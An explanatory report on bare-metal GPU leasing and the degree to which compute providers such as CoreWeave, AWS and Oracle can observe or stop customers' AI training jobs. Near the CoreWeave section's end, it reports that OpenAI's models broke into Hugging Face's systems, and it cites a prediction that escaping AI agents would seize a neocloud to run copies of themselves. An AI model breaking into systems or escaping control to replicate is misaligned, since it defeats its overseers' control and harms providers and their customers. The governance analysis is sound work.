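# Bare-metal GPU leasing and customer-run schedulers: what a compute provider can see and stop

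## Who runs each layer of a rented GPU cluster

In bare-metal GPU leasing, a customer rents whole physical servers built around graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. The customer installs its own operating system, which runs on the hardware with no provider software in between. Companies that train large AI models rent thousands of these servers and join them into clusters that can work on one task together. Many also run their own scheduler, the program that decides which job runs on which machines and when. The provider keeps the building, the power supply and usually the machines.

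Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, and few companies can supply that many, so several proposals for governing AI rely on those companies. The proposals assume that a provider can tell what a customer is running and can stop it, but its ability to do either depends on who runs each part of the cluster.

### From the building to the job

The bottom layer of a cluster is a building with electricity and cooling. The next layer is the servers, also called nodes. Each holds several GPUs, commonly eight, along with ordinary processors, memory and firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware. Most data-centre servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer on the server's board that can power the machine on or off and read its sensors without using its operating system.

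The network connects the servers to one another, to storage and to the outside world. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) documents a modest cluster of 63 servers and 504 GPUs in unusual detail. The Korean developer Upstage used the cluster in late 2025 to train Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion parameters. The cluster used Lablup's own scheduling software and had three physically separate networks, one for traffic between GPUs, one for storage and one for management. Servers in some other clusters also have a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, which a provider can use to control a server's network and storage from outside the server's operating system.

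The operating system comes next, with the drivers that let programs use the GPUs. Virtual machines add a layer beneath it, the hypervisor, which is provider software that splits a physical server into several virtual ones. The scheduler runs on top of the operating system and spans all the servers. The top layer is the job, which consists of the customer's code, its data and the model it is training or serving to users.

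A control plane is the software that creates, connects, monitors and removes machines or jobs. A cluster can have two control planes, one for machines, which usually belongs to the provider, and one for jobs, which belongs to whoever runs the scheduler. Much of the confusion about what a cloud company controls comes from treating the two as one.

### One training job, from submission to restart

Slurm, the best-known scheduler for large clusters, is free and open-source and dates from 2002. It runs on more than half of the world's 100 fastest supercomputers, according to NVIDIA, which bought Slurm's developer, SchedMD, in December 2025. The common alternative is Kubernetes, a more general system for running software across many machines. In Slurm, a central controller keeps the queue and the list of machines, and a small program on each server waits for work, runs it and reports back, according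 to SchedMD's overview.

To train a model on 60 servers, an engineer submits a short script that specifies how many servers the job needs and which program to start. The controller gives the job a number and places it in the queue. When enough servers are free, the controller allocates them and the program starts on each one. A large training run needs all its servers at once because the GPUs must all make contact before the first calculation. A job that held only 50 of its 60 servers would sit idle and keep those 50 from everyone else. Lablup's scheduler, Sokovan, therefore grants all 60 or leaves the whole request in the queue.

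The program then loads the model and data from storage and begins training. Loading took a median of 31 minutes in the Solar Open project. The servers exchange results at every step, so the slowest server limits the speed of the others. About every two hours, the program saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and everything else it needs to resume.

Upstage's training runs ended abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours, or about once every 56 hours. Larger clusters fail more often. Lablup cites a count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, or nearly eight a day. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) reports about two infrastructure failures a day on another cluster, Acme.

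When a server stops responding, Slurm's controller waits for a set time and then marks it as down, as Nielsen (2026), a cluster administrator, explained on Slurm's user mailing list. By default, Slurm then ends the whole job, including the work on the healthy servers. It can put the job back in the queue, in which case the job keeps its number and its restart count goes up, according to a user guide from the University of Utah. The script starts again from its first line, so the training program has to find the last checkpoint and resume from it.

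In the Solar Open project, software retried failed jobs without human involvement after a median of 11 minutes, including at night and at weekends. When automatic retries worked, the median interruption was 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for manual restarts. But 8 of 12 chains of retries failed, and one job failed 30 times in a row because nobody had fixed the underlying fault. In another case, technicians replaced broken hardware but nobody renewed the GPU software licences, so the job could not get the 60 servers it needed and the retries failed for hours.

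### The records a job leaves

Slurm can record each job's name, the user who submitted it, the servers it used, its start and end times and whether it succeeded. An administrator can send these records to a text file or a database, keep more detail (including the submitted script), delete old entries on a schedule, or store no job information at all, according to SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits*. The root user, who has full rights over the system, can read everyone's records. Whoever administers the scheduler makes these choices, so if that is the customer, the provider has no job records unless the customer hands them over.

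Such records show how large a job was and how long it ran, but not what it computed. They still add a good deal to what the hardware alone reveals. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) matched two and a half years of GPU error reports against Slurm's logs and attributed a job's failure to a GPU error if the error came within the twenty seconds before it. The study found 4,322 such failures. The error reports alone would have shown that chips were failing, but not whose work was lost.

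The second kind of record is telemetry, which consists of measurements such as power draw, chip utilisation and network traffic, collected while machines run. On the Solar Open cluster, four collecting programs on each server took readings every 30 seconds and built up about 126 gigabytes in 55 days. GPU utilisation stayed above 99 per cent except for brief dips every 2 hours and 13 minutes, when the job saved a checkpoint and writes to storage jumped. These programs run inside the operating system, so their data belong to whoever controls it. Power draw and traffic between servers can also be measured from outside the operating system, and whoever runs the storage can see storage traffic.

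### Six ways to rent

Customers can buy access at several levels, and each step up hands them more of the stack.

On a managed AI platform, the customer supplies code and data and the provider does the rest, including finding machines for the job. Canini, Benson and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud abstractions for AI workloads*, give Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's SageMaker as examples, and note that customers learn little about the underlying hardware. A customer renting virtual machines runs its own operating system and scheduler on top of the provider's hypervisor. On a managed cluster, the provider installs and maintains the scheduler, while the customer submits jobs and sets their priorities.

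Bare metal removes the hypervisor, and the customer becomes responsible for all the software on the server. A provider reserves a single-tenant cluster for one customer and often builds it for that customer. The software can follow any of the earlier patterns, although customers of that size usually run their own. Finally, a customer can lease space and power in a data centre and install its own chips, in which case the data centre company is closer to a landlord than to a cloud provider.

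The order is approximate in the middle. Customers who rent virtual machines run their own scheduler and those who rent a managed cluster do not, but the managed cluster may run on servers without a hypervisor. The table shows the usual arrangement, and individual contracts vary.

| Form of rental | Building and power | Servers and firmware | Network | Operating system | Scheduler | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
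| Managed AI platform | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Customer |
| Virtual machines | Provider | Provider, with hypervisor | Provider | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Managed cluster | Provider | Provider | Provider | Shared | Provider runs it, customer sets priorities | Customer |
| Bare metal | Provider | Provider | Provider | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Single-tenant cluster | Provider | Provider | Provider, sometimes shared | Usually customer | Usually customer | Customer |
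| Leased space, customer's chips | Landlord | Customer | Customer, apart from outside lines | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The "provider" of a cluster can be several companies. On the Solar Open cluster, SK Telecom ran the cloud operations, Lablup supplied the scheduling software, NVIDIA looked after the hardware, VAST Data looked after the storage, and Upstage built the model. An inspector seeking that cluster's job records and storage traffic would have had to identify the right company for each.

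### Why customers want the lower layers

Running a scheduler and a few thousand operating systems is hard work, and customers who take it on give three main reasons: performance, secrecy and control over failures.

The performance argument for bare metal is that a hypervisor uses some of the machine's resources and hides part of its layout. Lablup cites a throughput gain of up to 30 per cent from placing a job's processors, memory and GPUs close together within a server. A small delay on one server can also slow the whole job, because the other servers have to wait for it. One study that Lablup cites found slow servers in 59 per cent of large training jobs on clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, with an average delay of about a third. These figures explain why customers care about every source of delay, but they do not show that hypervisors cause much of it, and a well-designed hypervisor may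 add little delay.

Renting bare metal reduces how much a customer must trust the provider to keep its models secret. A finished model is a set of files that a thief could copy, and some of the largest cloud companies sell models that compete with their customers' own. Cloud companies promise not to look at customer data without permission, except where the law or the upkeep of the service requires it. On a virtual machine, the customer relies on that promise partly because the provider runs a hypervisor, which is privileged software, directly beneath the customer's system. Bare metal removes that hypervisor, but the customer still has to trust the provider with the physical machine, its firmware and the network.

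Control over failures may be the largest customers' strongest reason to run their own scheduler, because large jobs fail often. Canini and colleagues observe that customers who rent infrastructure have to handle job placement and recovery themselves, while the provider knows about faulty hardware but cannot see the job. Customers with their own scheduler can at least decide when to save, when to retry and which servers to avoid. On the Solar Open cluster, operators noticed that training ran slower when certain servers took part. Those servers reported no error, so hardware data alone would not have revealed the problem. The operators kept them out by assigning them small single-server jobs, so that the scheduler would pass them over. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions.

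Limiting what the provider can see can make faults harder to diagnose. When Upstage first scaled up to 60 servers, loading the data took more than eight hours. The application's logs showed only a delay, and each server's storage traffic looked normal by itself. By comparing their measurements, the five companies found that the servers were sending the storage system many small, scattered requests instead of the large, orderly ones everyone expected. The fix cut loading to under eight minutes. Customers therefore have a commercial reason to let providers see some telemetry, even without a legal duty, and a regulator could build on that more easily than on a demand for data nobody wants to share.

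### Four roles for a provider

Provider-level compute control is a computing provider's ability to know what customers do with its computing power and to restrict them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) divides the idea into four roles and models it on industries that already police their customers for the state. Airlines, for example, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

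The first role is securing, which means protecting the customer's models and data from theft. Providers already do part of this by guarding the building, updating the firmware and running the network defences, but they leave customers to protect whatever they run themselves. The split depends on the type of rental, so a bare-metal customer has more to protect than a customer of a managed platform.

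Record keeping means collecting and retaining information about who used which machines and for how long, most of which providers need for billing. It requires no analysis, unlike verification, in which the provider checks something. The simplest check is of identity. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, borrowed from banking, would require a provider to establish who a customer is and who owns it. Checking the customer's work is harder. Workload classification tries to infer from telemetry or billing data what kind of job is running, such as training a model or answering users' questions. Compute accounting estimates how many operations a customer used. Even on bare metal, a provider can get a rough figure from its own invoices by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the hours of rental and an assumed rate of utilisation. Finer measurements need access that bare metal tends to remove,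 and Heim and colleagues list chip utilisation among the data that are difficult to collect there.

The last role is enforcing, which means restricting or refusing access to computing power. A provider might do so because a law requires it, a regulator orders it or the customer has broken the terms of service.

All four roles depend on the provider being willing to act against its customer. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a company that both owns the data centre and develops the model would be checking itself, and they suggest direct inspection or protection for whistleblowers in such cases. A milder version of the problem arises whenever one customer accounts for a large share of a provider's revenue.

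### Stopping an account and stopping a job

A lab might rent 1,000 servers and use 600 to train a new model, 300 to run a public chatbot and 100 for safety tests. A regulator might then order a halt to the training run.

Account-level enforcement means cutting off all of the lab's access to the machines. This stops the training, but it also stops the chatbot and the safety tests. A provider can do this on nearly any form of rental because it controls the machines and the network. The side effects make it a measure for emergencies or flagrant breaches, and a regulator may hesitate to order it, as may a provider to carry it out.

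Job-level enforcement stops the training run and leaves other jobs running. In Slurm, anyone with administrator's rights over the scheduler can cancel a job with a single command and the job's number. Heim and colleagues, who call this "model-level" enforcement, judged it impossible at present without seeing the customer's code or data. Identifying the forbidden job may well require seeing them, or at least a good inference from outside, but cancelling it once identified requires only control of the scheduler. On a managed cluster, the provider can cancel jobs even when it can't tell which one is forbidden, so a regulator that could name the job would have a way to stop it.

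On bare metal, the customer controls the list of jobs and the command to cancel one, while the provider can act only on servers. If the provider knew which 600 servers the training run was using, it could switch them off, but the scheduler would handle that like an ordinary breakdown. According to *Scenario 2*, a page in the Amazon Web Services documentation, a job that loses its server goes back into the queue by default. The provider could also take away 500 servers, one of the gentler measures that Heim and colleagues mention, along with slowing access and fines. A job that needs 600 servers could not then run without changes. But the lab would decide how to use the 500 that remained, and it might close the chatbot and reconfigure the training run to fit.

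The provider's remaining option is to ask the lab to cancel the job. If the lab did, the provider would see only a fall in power draw and network traffic on several hundred machines, and it would have to take the lab's word for which job had ended.

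## CoreWeave's managed clusters on bare-metal servers

A provider can run a good deal of its own software on a server that has no hypervisor. CoreWeave, an American cloud company that specialises in GPUs, sells clusters in which jobs run directly on the hardware while CoreWeave operates the system that assigns them to servers. It can therefore see more than a provider that only hands over machines, and its software can take a server away in the middle of a job.

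CoreWeave customers can rent managed Kubernetes, managed Slurm on top of Kubernetes, or bare metal without a managed scheduler, according to *CoreWeave*, a late-2025 review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis. None of the three options uses virtual machines. Nearly all of CoreWeave's customers want whole servers, so the company has little reason to split them up.

### Who runs Kubernetes and Slurm

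Kubernetes runs work in pods. A pod holds one or more containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need. The Kubernetes control plane includes an API server, which receives every request to create, inspect or delete a pod; a database called etcd, which stores the state of the cluster; and a scheduler, which picks a server for each pod. CoreWeave runs all three on its managed service, CoreWeave Kubernetes Service (CKS). Customers run their own pods but may not reconfigure the control plane. If a customer changes a component that CoreWeave manages, CoreWeave's automation changes it back.

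CoreWeave's version of Slurm is called SUNK, short for Slurm on Kubernetes. It puts the part of Slurm that runs on each server inside a Kubernetes pod, so Kubernetes starts Slurm's workers and Slurm then gives them jobs.

SUNK comes in two modes, according to CoreWeave's *SUNK Self-Service*. In Self-Service mode, the customer describes the cluster it wants in a single configuration file, and CoreWeave creates and operates it, including Slurm's controller, its database and the machines where users log in. In Standard mode, the customer installs and operates those components. Slurm's controller and database run inside the customer's cluster, but in Self-Service mode a supervising program in CoreWeave's control plane maintains them from outside.

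A Self-Service cluster has two schedulers, and CoreWeave operates both. The customer still submits and manages the jobs and writes the rules for whose jobs run first.

### CoreWeave's software on the customer's servers

CoreWeave supplies the operating system on CKS, maintains its image and the GPU and network drivers, and lets customers choose among published versions. The servers keep no configuration of their own and fetch their settings from CoreWeave each time they start, according to CoreWeave's *Node lifecycle*.

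Some of CoreWeave's Kubernetes components also run on the customer's servers. Others run on CoreWeave's side, and since July 2025 CoreWeave has not set up separate control-plane servers inside customers' clusters. Requests for container images go through a regional proxy that CoreWeave runs to speed up downloads. CoreWeave will turn the proxy off on request, but it still caches the images' metadata. It can presumably tell from the metadata which images a cluster uses, though an image's name may reveal little about the program inside.

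CoreWeave collects the most data through its health checks. Once an hour, it tests idle servers by running all their GPUs for 20 to 30 minutes, stopping if a customer's job needs the chips. While jobs are running, it collects telemetry both through the operating system ("in-band") and by a route independent of it ("out-of-band"). It also monitors logs for anomalies, checks the network between servers several times a day and keeps past results to predict failures.

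NVIDIA's standard monitoring software omits some temperature sensors that can reveal a badly cooled chip, so CoreWeave wrote its own tools to read them, as Nanos and colleagues describe. Other tools compare errors across the network. If several servers connected to one switch port report errors together, the software attributes the errors to the switch. If an error follows a piece of equipment after technicians move it, the software attributes the error to that equipment or its cables.

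CoreWeave collects these readings to find faults, but utilisation and network readings are also inputs to workload classification. A regulator could ask CoreWeave to attempt such classification without first requiring new sensors.

### One failing server

Suppose a training job is using 60 CKS servers through SUNK, and a GPU in one of them develops a memory fault. NVIDIA's driver reports that the chip needs a reset. According to CoreWeave's *State transitions*, monitoring software marks the server for a reboot and then cordons it, so the scheduler stops placing new work there. The fault may not be serious, so the training job continues and the reboot waits.

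SUNK keeps a label on each Slurm worker's pod that shows whether a Slurm job is running on it, and the software uses this label to determine when it can reboot the server. While the reboot is pending, the system also issues messages naming the pods that are delaying it. When the job ends, the software clears the server, reboots it and returns it to the cluster.

After a confirmed hardware fault or severe overheating, CKS begins evicting the pods at once, which ends the programs inside them. If the customer has labelled a pod as needing time to clean up, it gets a grace period, 30 seconds by default. Other pods get none, even if CKS would have waited for them after a milder fault. The training job loses one of its 60 workers, which by default ends the job.

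CKS then removes the server from the customer's cluster and delivers a replacement. Customers can choose to receive the replacement before the old server leaves. Otherwise the cluster may be a server short for 20 to 40 minutes, and a job that needs all 60 servers cannot restart in that time unless the customer has a spare. The faulty server goes back to CoreWeave's fleet for repair. A full set of tests takes about 48 hours, and if the server fails them, CoreWeave sets it aside until one of its operators investigates.

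CoreWeave does all this without asking the customer for permission each time. It advises customers to save checkpoints often and to avoid tying a long job to one server. It also has a commercial reason to interrupt work. Since March 2026, it has offered cheaper access to unused machines on the condition that it can take them back.

A provider can therefore act on servers in the middle of a job, and CoreWeave does so as routine maintenance. The repair system would still be a clumsy way to stop a forbidden training run, because it picks servers by their hardware condition and supplies replacements on which the job can resume.

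CoreWeave can target a single job more precisely. Because it runs the API server, its administrators could delete that job's pods. In Self-Service, they could also cancel the job in Slurm, since CoreWeave operates the controller. In its documentation, CoreWeave says it controls these systems to maintain them, and a customer would probably see any other use of that control as a serious breach of trust unless the contract or the law provided for it.

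### What the job records contain and who may read them

A customer can submit work to Kubernetes without using Slurm. The control plane then holds each pod's name, the number of GPUs it requested, the server it runs on and the time it started. CoreWeave could use these records to work out how many servers a job used and for how long.

CoreWeave learns less from Kubernetes about Slurm jobs. Kubernetes holds a worker pod for each server and a label showing whether the worker is busy, but the job's name and the user who submitted it are recorded in Slurm. Slurm's job accounting uses a MySQL database, according to CoreWeave's *SUNK (Slurm on Kubernetes)*. In Self-Service, CoreWeave operates that database and could read it. In Standard mode, the customer operates it, but on servers whose operating system CoreWeave supplies.

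CoreWeave may also know who the users are. A customer gives an employee access to a Self-Service cluster by adding that person to a group in CoreWeave's identity system, and each user needs a login key on a CoreWeave profile. The user name in a Slurm record can then lead to an individual's account, whereas KYC rules alone would identify only the company.

CoreWeave has fairly detailed billing data that can be used for compute accounting. In September 2026, it began letting customers export hourly usage data, and its billing pages separate measured usage from billed usage.

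CoreWeave's 2025 purchase of Weights & Biases gave it another source of information about customers' training. Engineers use that company's software to log the settings of each training run and its results over time, neither of which Slurm records. A customer that chooses to use the hosted version therefore gives a CoreWeave subsidiary a better description of its training than the scheduler could.

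Being able to read a record does not entitle CoreWeave to use it. CoreWeave says that it limits employees' access to customer data to "critical operations". The summary of responsibilities that contains this promise does not define the phrase or state whether a job's name, owner and duration count as customer data. A regulator would want these details, and a provider could plausibly treat them as either the customer's secrets or its own operating records.

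Customers have some means of enforcing the promise. Since March 2026, CoreWeave has let them control and audit its employees' access to their clusters. Staff need the customer's approval for privileged access, and the system records their sessions, including keystrokes, according to Nanos and colleagues. These arrangements let a customer check on CoreWeave but do little for an outside inspector, who would need a legal power or the consent of the customer under investigation.

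Support work can also give CoreWeave's staff a good idea of what customers do. CoreWeave has advertised for engineers to help customers with bare-metal GPU fleets and to develop "a deep understanding of customer workloads". Engineers learn about workloads through conversation and troubleshooting, so they may know a job's purpose even if no database records it. This knowledge is hard to audit and can easily be lost when staff leave.

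### When the customer brings its own scheduler

Customers on CKS can replace CoreWeave's scheduler with another, such as Volcano or the KAI Scheduler. CoreWeave asks them to contact its support team first, because its hourly tests do not yield to jobs from those schedulers by default. CoreWeave no longer decides where the jobs run, but the API server still holds a record of every pod. With SUNK in Standard mode, the customer takes over the job queue and the database, while CoreWeave still monitors the servers and removes faulty ones.

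When a customer rents the hardware without CKS or SUNK, CoreWeave still prepares each server before delivery, which includes updating the firmware of its management controller and GPUs. It also still monitors the network that connects the servers and inspects it by hand every week. It records network links that keep dropping but takes no automatic action. A customer that wants a server repaired can request its removal through a dedicated interface. The job records and operating system logs belong to the customer, who also decides whether to interrupt a job for repairs.

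| Record or power | SUNK Self-Service | SUNK Standard | Bare metal, customer's scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes control plane | CoreWeave | CoreWeave | Customer, if it uses Kubernetes |
| Slurm controller and job database | CoreWeave | Customer | Customer |
| Names, owners and durations of Slurm jobs | CoreWeave can read them | Customer; CoreWeave sees which servers are busy | Customer |
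| Readings from inside servers during jobs | CoreWeave and customer | CoreWeave and customer | Customer |
| Removing a faulty server | CoreWeave, automatically | CoreWeave, automatically | CoreWeave, at the customer's request |
| Cancelling one Slurm job | CoreWeave or customer | Customer | Customer |

In every column, CoreWeave still runs the buildings and the network, issues the invoices, and has some control from outside the server. It shares some of that outside control with very large customers. According to Nanos and colleagues, these customers can reach the management controllers of their own servers, but CoreWeave blocks access to anyone else's.

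The customers of most interest to a regulator are probably in the last column. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, write that leading AI labs take bare-metal clusters and generally give the provider read-only access. With that access, a provider might be able to watch a system but could not cancel a job. The claim is a generalisation from SemiAnalysis' industry contacts, without figures or named labs, so it doesn't show what any particular contract allows.

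CoreWeave also depends heavily on a few customers, which gives it a reason not to interfere with their work. By September 2025, OpenAI had committed to spend $22.4 billion with the company, mainly on training, and Meta had signed a deal worth $14.2 billion through 2031.

### How other GPU clouds compare

CoreWeave is an unusually well-run "neocloud", a cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs. The market now has about 200 neoclouds, according to *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave* (Scott, 2026). Scott also describes an industry review in which testers deliberately caused a fault in a rack of NVIDIA chips. CoreWeave and Nebius came out ahead of the other providers.

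SemiAnalysis rates providers in ClusterMAX. It runs real workloads on their clusters, reads their documentation, talks to their customers and judges them on ten criteria, including security, monitoring and reliability, according to its *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works*. The latest edition, *ClusterMAX 3.0* by Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026), came out in September. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt published some of the security findings in August, after four months of tests on 32 clusters from 25 providers.

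In a check of four common pieces of software, one Microsoft Azure environment met the minimum version for all four, while a provider in SemiAnalysis' low Bronze tier met none. A different Azure environment had an outdated NVIDIA driver, so a company's good rating does not guarantee that a given cluster is sound.

The providers also differed in how much access they had to customers' machines. One confirmed that a single key it held gave full administrator rights on every server in the test cluster, whereas CoreWeave's staff need the customer's approval for privileged access. A rule that assumed all providers had the same view of their customers would overestimate what some can see and underestimate what others can.

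One provider gave the testers access to a monitoring dashboard that showed another customer's machine by mistake. The testers then found that they could use the dashboard's access key to read every customer's logs and measurements. These included live GPU utilisation, the names of Slurm projects and Kubernetes pods, and the number of requests that customers' AI models were answering. The customers included banks, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The provider had collected much of what a regulator might ask for just to run its service, and had protected it badly.

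The testers told the providers about every flaw, and either received written confirmation of each fix or verified it themselves. The providers had supplied the clusters for testing, so ordinary customers may well get worse ones, although one provider said a safeguard was missing because it had hurried to deliver the machines.

SemiAnalysis also considers it bad design if a provider's employees can get privileged access to customers' logs and dashboards without permission. This is sensible security advice, but it makes provider-level oversight harder, because a provider that follows it must ask the customer before looking closely or rely on records it holds for other reasons.

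In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, called neoclouds' cybersecurity "limited" in a post on 1 September, which Nanos and colleagues reproduce. He predicted that the next AI agents to escape control would try to take over a neocloud and run more copies of themselves. He urged neoclouds to strengthen their defences and asked companies whose models are good at cybersecurity to help.

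The provider's control plane would be the most valuable target for an intruder of that kind, because it assigns machines to customers and controls what can run on them. Someone who broke into CoreWeave's control plane could inspect and stop work on its managed clusters. Giving providers more control over their customers' jobs, as some governance proposals would, therefore also makes a break-in more damaging, and the tests suggest that many providers are not ready for that.

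## Bare-metal servers from AWS and Oracle

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle both rent out bare-metal servers on which the customer runs everything from the operating system up, including the scheduler. CoreWeave keeps its own software on its managed servers, but AWS and Oracle can manage a bare-metal server without doing so. They use small separate computers inside the same case, which the customer's programs cannot reach. These computers give the provider firm control over the machine but very little knowledge of the customer's jobs.

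### The provider's computers inside the server

In older clouds, the hypervisor split a server into virtual machines, connected them to the network and storage, and carried out orders from the provider's control plane. A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, so AWS and Oracle moved the connections and the handling of control plane orders to separate hardware.

AWS launched its design, Nitro, in 2017, according to a company statement in Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the customer's software runs on the server's main board, while everything that connects the server to the outside world runs on Nitro Cards, which have their own processors and firmware. One card, the Nitro Controller, is the only route between the server and AWS's control planes, and it manages the whole machine's firmware. It controls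 the main board through the Nitro Security Chip, which can keep the main processors stopped and block changes to their firmware. AWS adds a hypervisor only when it wants to divide the server.

Oracle uses a "cloud control computer" to handle the network and a separate root-of-trust card to clean the server's firmware between customers, according to an Oracle blog post that Carne co-wrote. Oracle's *Isolated Network Virtualization* describes the network device as a custom-designed SmartNIC. SmartNIC is another term for a DPU, and AWS's Nitro Cards are also DPUs.

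Smaller providers can copy this arrangement without designing their own hardware. NVIDIA publishes software for managing bare-metal servers that uses DPUs to isolate customers from one another and leaves the choice of operating system open. It is designed on the principle that "the machine is untrustworthy".

### From request to return

Before Oracle offers a server to a customer, it cuts the power, which empties the memory, and rewrites the firmware. The root-of-trust card starts before most other parts. It gets a known-good copy of the management controller's firmware from Oracle's control plane, erases the controller's storage and installs the copy. The management controller then restarts and does the same for the BIOS, the firmware that starts the main processor. Once the main processor is running, Oracle's tools wipe and rewrite the firmware of the network cards, disks and GPUs. If any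 of these steps fails, Oracle keeps the server out of use until its security team investigates.

When a customer asks for a server, the control plane chooses one and tells the cloud control computer which networks and storage the server may reach. It then starts the server, and the customer's operating system takes control.

From then on, the server's ordinary network traffic passes through the cloud control computer, although the customer sees only a normal network card. The device drops packets with forged source addresses, applies the customer's own rules about permitted connections, and determines whether each remaining packet should go to another of the customer's servers, an Oracle service or the internet.

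To start a virtual server, AWS's Nitro Controller passes the order to the hypervisor. A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, so the controller acts through the Security Chip and a private link to the management controller, according to AWS's *Passive communications design*. The Nitro Controller never initiates contact with the control plane, which periodically polls it for measurements and a log of the commands it has received. AWS should therefore have a record of every start, stop and reset it ordered, which an auditor could compare with the customer's account of an interruption.

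When an Oracle customer returns a server, Oracle immediately erases the disks and rewrites the firmware again. This protects the next customer from anything the last one left behind. In 2019 the security firm Eclypsium planted code in the management controller of a bare-metal server at a different cloud company, returned the server, and later received the same server with the code still there.

Oracle lets customers change firmware settings, because some want to, and deals with this risk by cleaning up afterwards. AWS uses the Security Chip to stop the main processors from changing firmware at all. Whenever a server starts, the chip also keeps the processors and the management controller from running until the Nitro Controller has verified their firmware.

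Oracle says that wiping a server leaves the customer's data inaccessible even to Oracle, so an inspector who arrives after the customer has returned the server will find no trace of the job on it. The remaining evidence will be the provider's records of the rental and whatever the customer has stored elsewhere.

### What the provider can observe

With no software on the server, the provider can still collect a fair amount of information.

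| What the provider can observe | Where the information comes from | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of servers, hours rented | Control plane and invoices | What the customer did in those hours |
| Power draw and temperature | Management controller and the building's meters | Which program is using the power |
| Whether a server is up, down or due for maintenance | Control plane | Whether a job is making progress |
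| Volume of traffic and the addresses at each end | DPU and network switches | What the messages contain |
| Storage space used, and the rate of reading and writing | DPU and storage service | What the files contain |
| Names and labels that the customer gives its machines | Control plane | Whether the names describe the work |

The provider cannot see which programs are running, their code, the job queue or the contents of memory. It generally also cannot see more detailed chip readings that require software on the server, such as how busy each GPU is.

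Oracle's monitoring products show where this boundary falls. Oracle's *Infrastructure Health Metrics* covers both virtual machines and bare metal, but gives the customer little more than whether a server is available and whether it needs maintenance. Oracle's network and storage services measure traffic through each virtual network card and activity on each storage volume. According to Oracle's *Compute Instance Metrics*, a program called the Oracle Cloud Agent supplies readings of what the server itself is doing. GPU health readings also require monitoring to be turned on for the server.

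The agent runs inside the customer's operating system. In *Enabling Monitoring for Compute Instances*, Oracle tells customers to install it if it is missing and to turn on its monitoring plugin. For virtual machines, Oracle can also read processor use directly from the hypervisor, according to its *Agentless Compute Metrics*. It has no such source on bare metal, so if a customer doesn't run the agent, Oracle has only the outside readings. Oracle advertises installing "zero software" on its bare-metal servers as an advantage.

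AWS says its monitoring service, CloudWatch, collects measurements that include processor use, data transfer and disk activity. Data transfer and disk activity pass through the Nitro Cards, so AWS can measure them without touching the main board. The cards also carry the text that the operating system prints to its console, such as start-up messages, which AWS makes available to the customer for troubleshooting. This text might reveal which operating system the customer uses, but is unlikely to reveal much about a training run.

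The Nitro Cards encrypt data on its way to storage and, on recent servers, traffic between AWS machines. The keys stay in the cards' own memory, where neither AWS staff nor the customer's software can reach them. AWS can therefore see how much of this data is sent and where it goes, but its staff cannot read it.

This blind spot results partly from AWS's engineering choices. AWS writes the cards' firmware and can update it while customers' work is running, so it could presumably monitor network and storage traffic more closely if it chose to or a law required it. It would then have to abandon a promise it uses to win customers. Even that monitoring would not reveal what happens in the memory of the main board or the GPUs.

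Large training clusters often have a separate network for traffic between GPUs, as the Solar Open cluster did. If that traffic bypasses the DPU, the provider has to measure it at the network switches. An observer who knew how much data 600 servers were exchanging, and with which other servers, could probably guess that they were working on one task. Experiments are needed to show how reliable such guesses would be.

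Names may be the easiest clue to use. AWS's service terms say that the names, labels and access rules customers attach to their machines are not customer content, and AWS advises customers not to put confidential information in them. If a lab labelled 600 servers with the name of its next model, AWS could read the label without breaking its promise about content. CoreWeave's summary of responsibilities leaves open whether a job's name counts as customer content. A label can also be out of date or mean nothing to an outsider.

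### What the provider can do to a running server

Suppose all 1,000 of the lab's rented servers are bare metal. The lab uses 600 for a training run that a regulator wants halted, and the rest for a chatbot and safety tests.

The provider can switch off a server, which stops every job on it. On AWS, the order would go from the control plane to the Nitro Controller, and from there to the management controller and the Security Chip. The order applies to the whole server, because none of these parts holds a list of jobs. If the lab's safety tests were small enough to run eight to a server, one on each GPU, switching off one of those servers would end all eight tests. Even if the provider learned which 600 servers the training run was using, the lab's scheduler could use a different set an hour later.

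Cutting the network is a little more selective, because a DPU applies its rules to addresses. The provider could block a server's connections to the internet but not to the lab's other servers. That would take the chatbot offline, since its users connect over the internet. It probably wouldn't interrupt the training run that the regulator wants to stop, because training servers mostly exchange data with one another and with storage. Blocking traffic between the 600 servers would halt the training within moments, but the provider would first have to know which servers those were.

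The provider could also cut off a storage volume. If the lab kept the training run's data and checkpoints on a volume used only for that run, cutting off that volume would come closer to stopping a single job than anything else the provider could do. The provider would still need to know which volume it was.

Finally, the provider can take servers back. Under its service terms, AWS may terminate or replace a customer's servers because of failure, retirement or "other AWS requirements", and customers waive any right of physical access to the equipment. AWS also sells Capacity Blocks, which are reservations of machines for machine learning, and it may shut down the customer's servers without notice in the last 30 minutes of a block. AWS, like CoreWeave, thus ends customers' work on whole machines as an ordinary part of its business.

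None of these powers lets the provider pick out one job without the lab's help. AWS's agreement requires customers to provide information about their content that AWS reasonably requests to check their compliance. A lab could answer such a request with its scheduler's records, which AWS could compare with rental hours, power draw and traffic. The comparison might expose a large discrepancy, such as 600 busy servers that the lab had described as idle, but it could not confirm that the lab had named the right job.

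### What staff may look at

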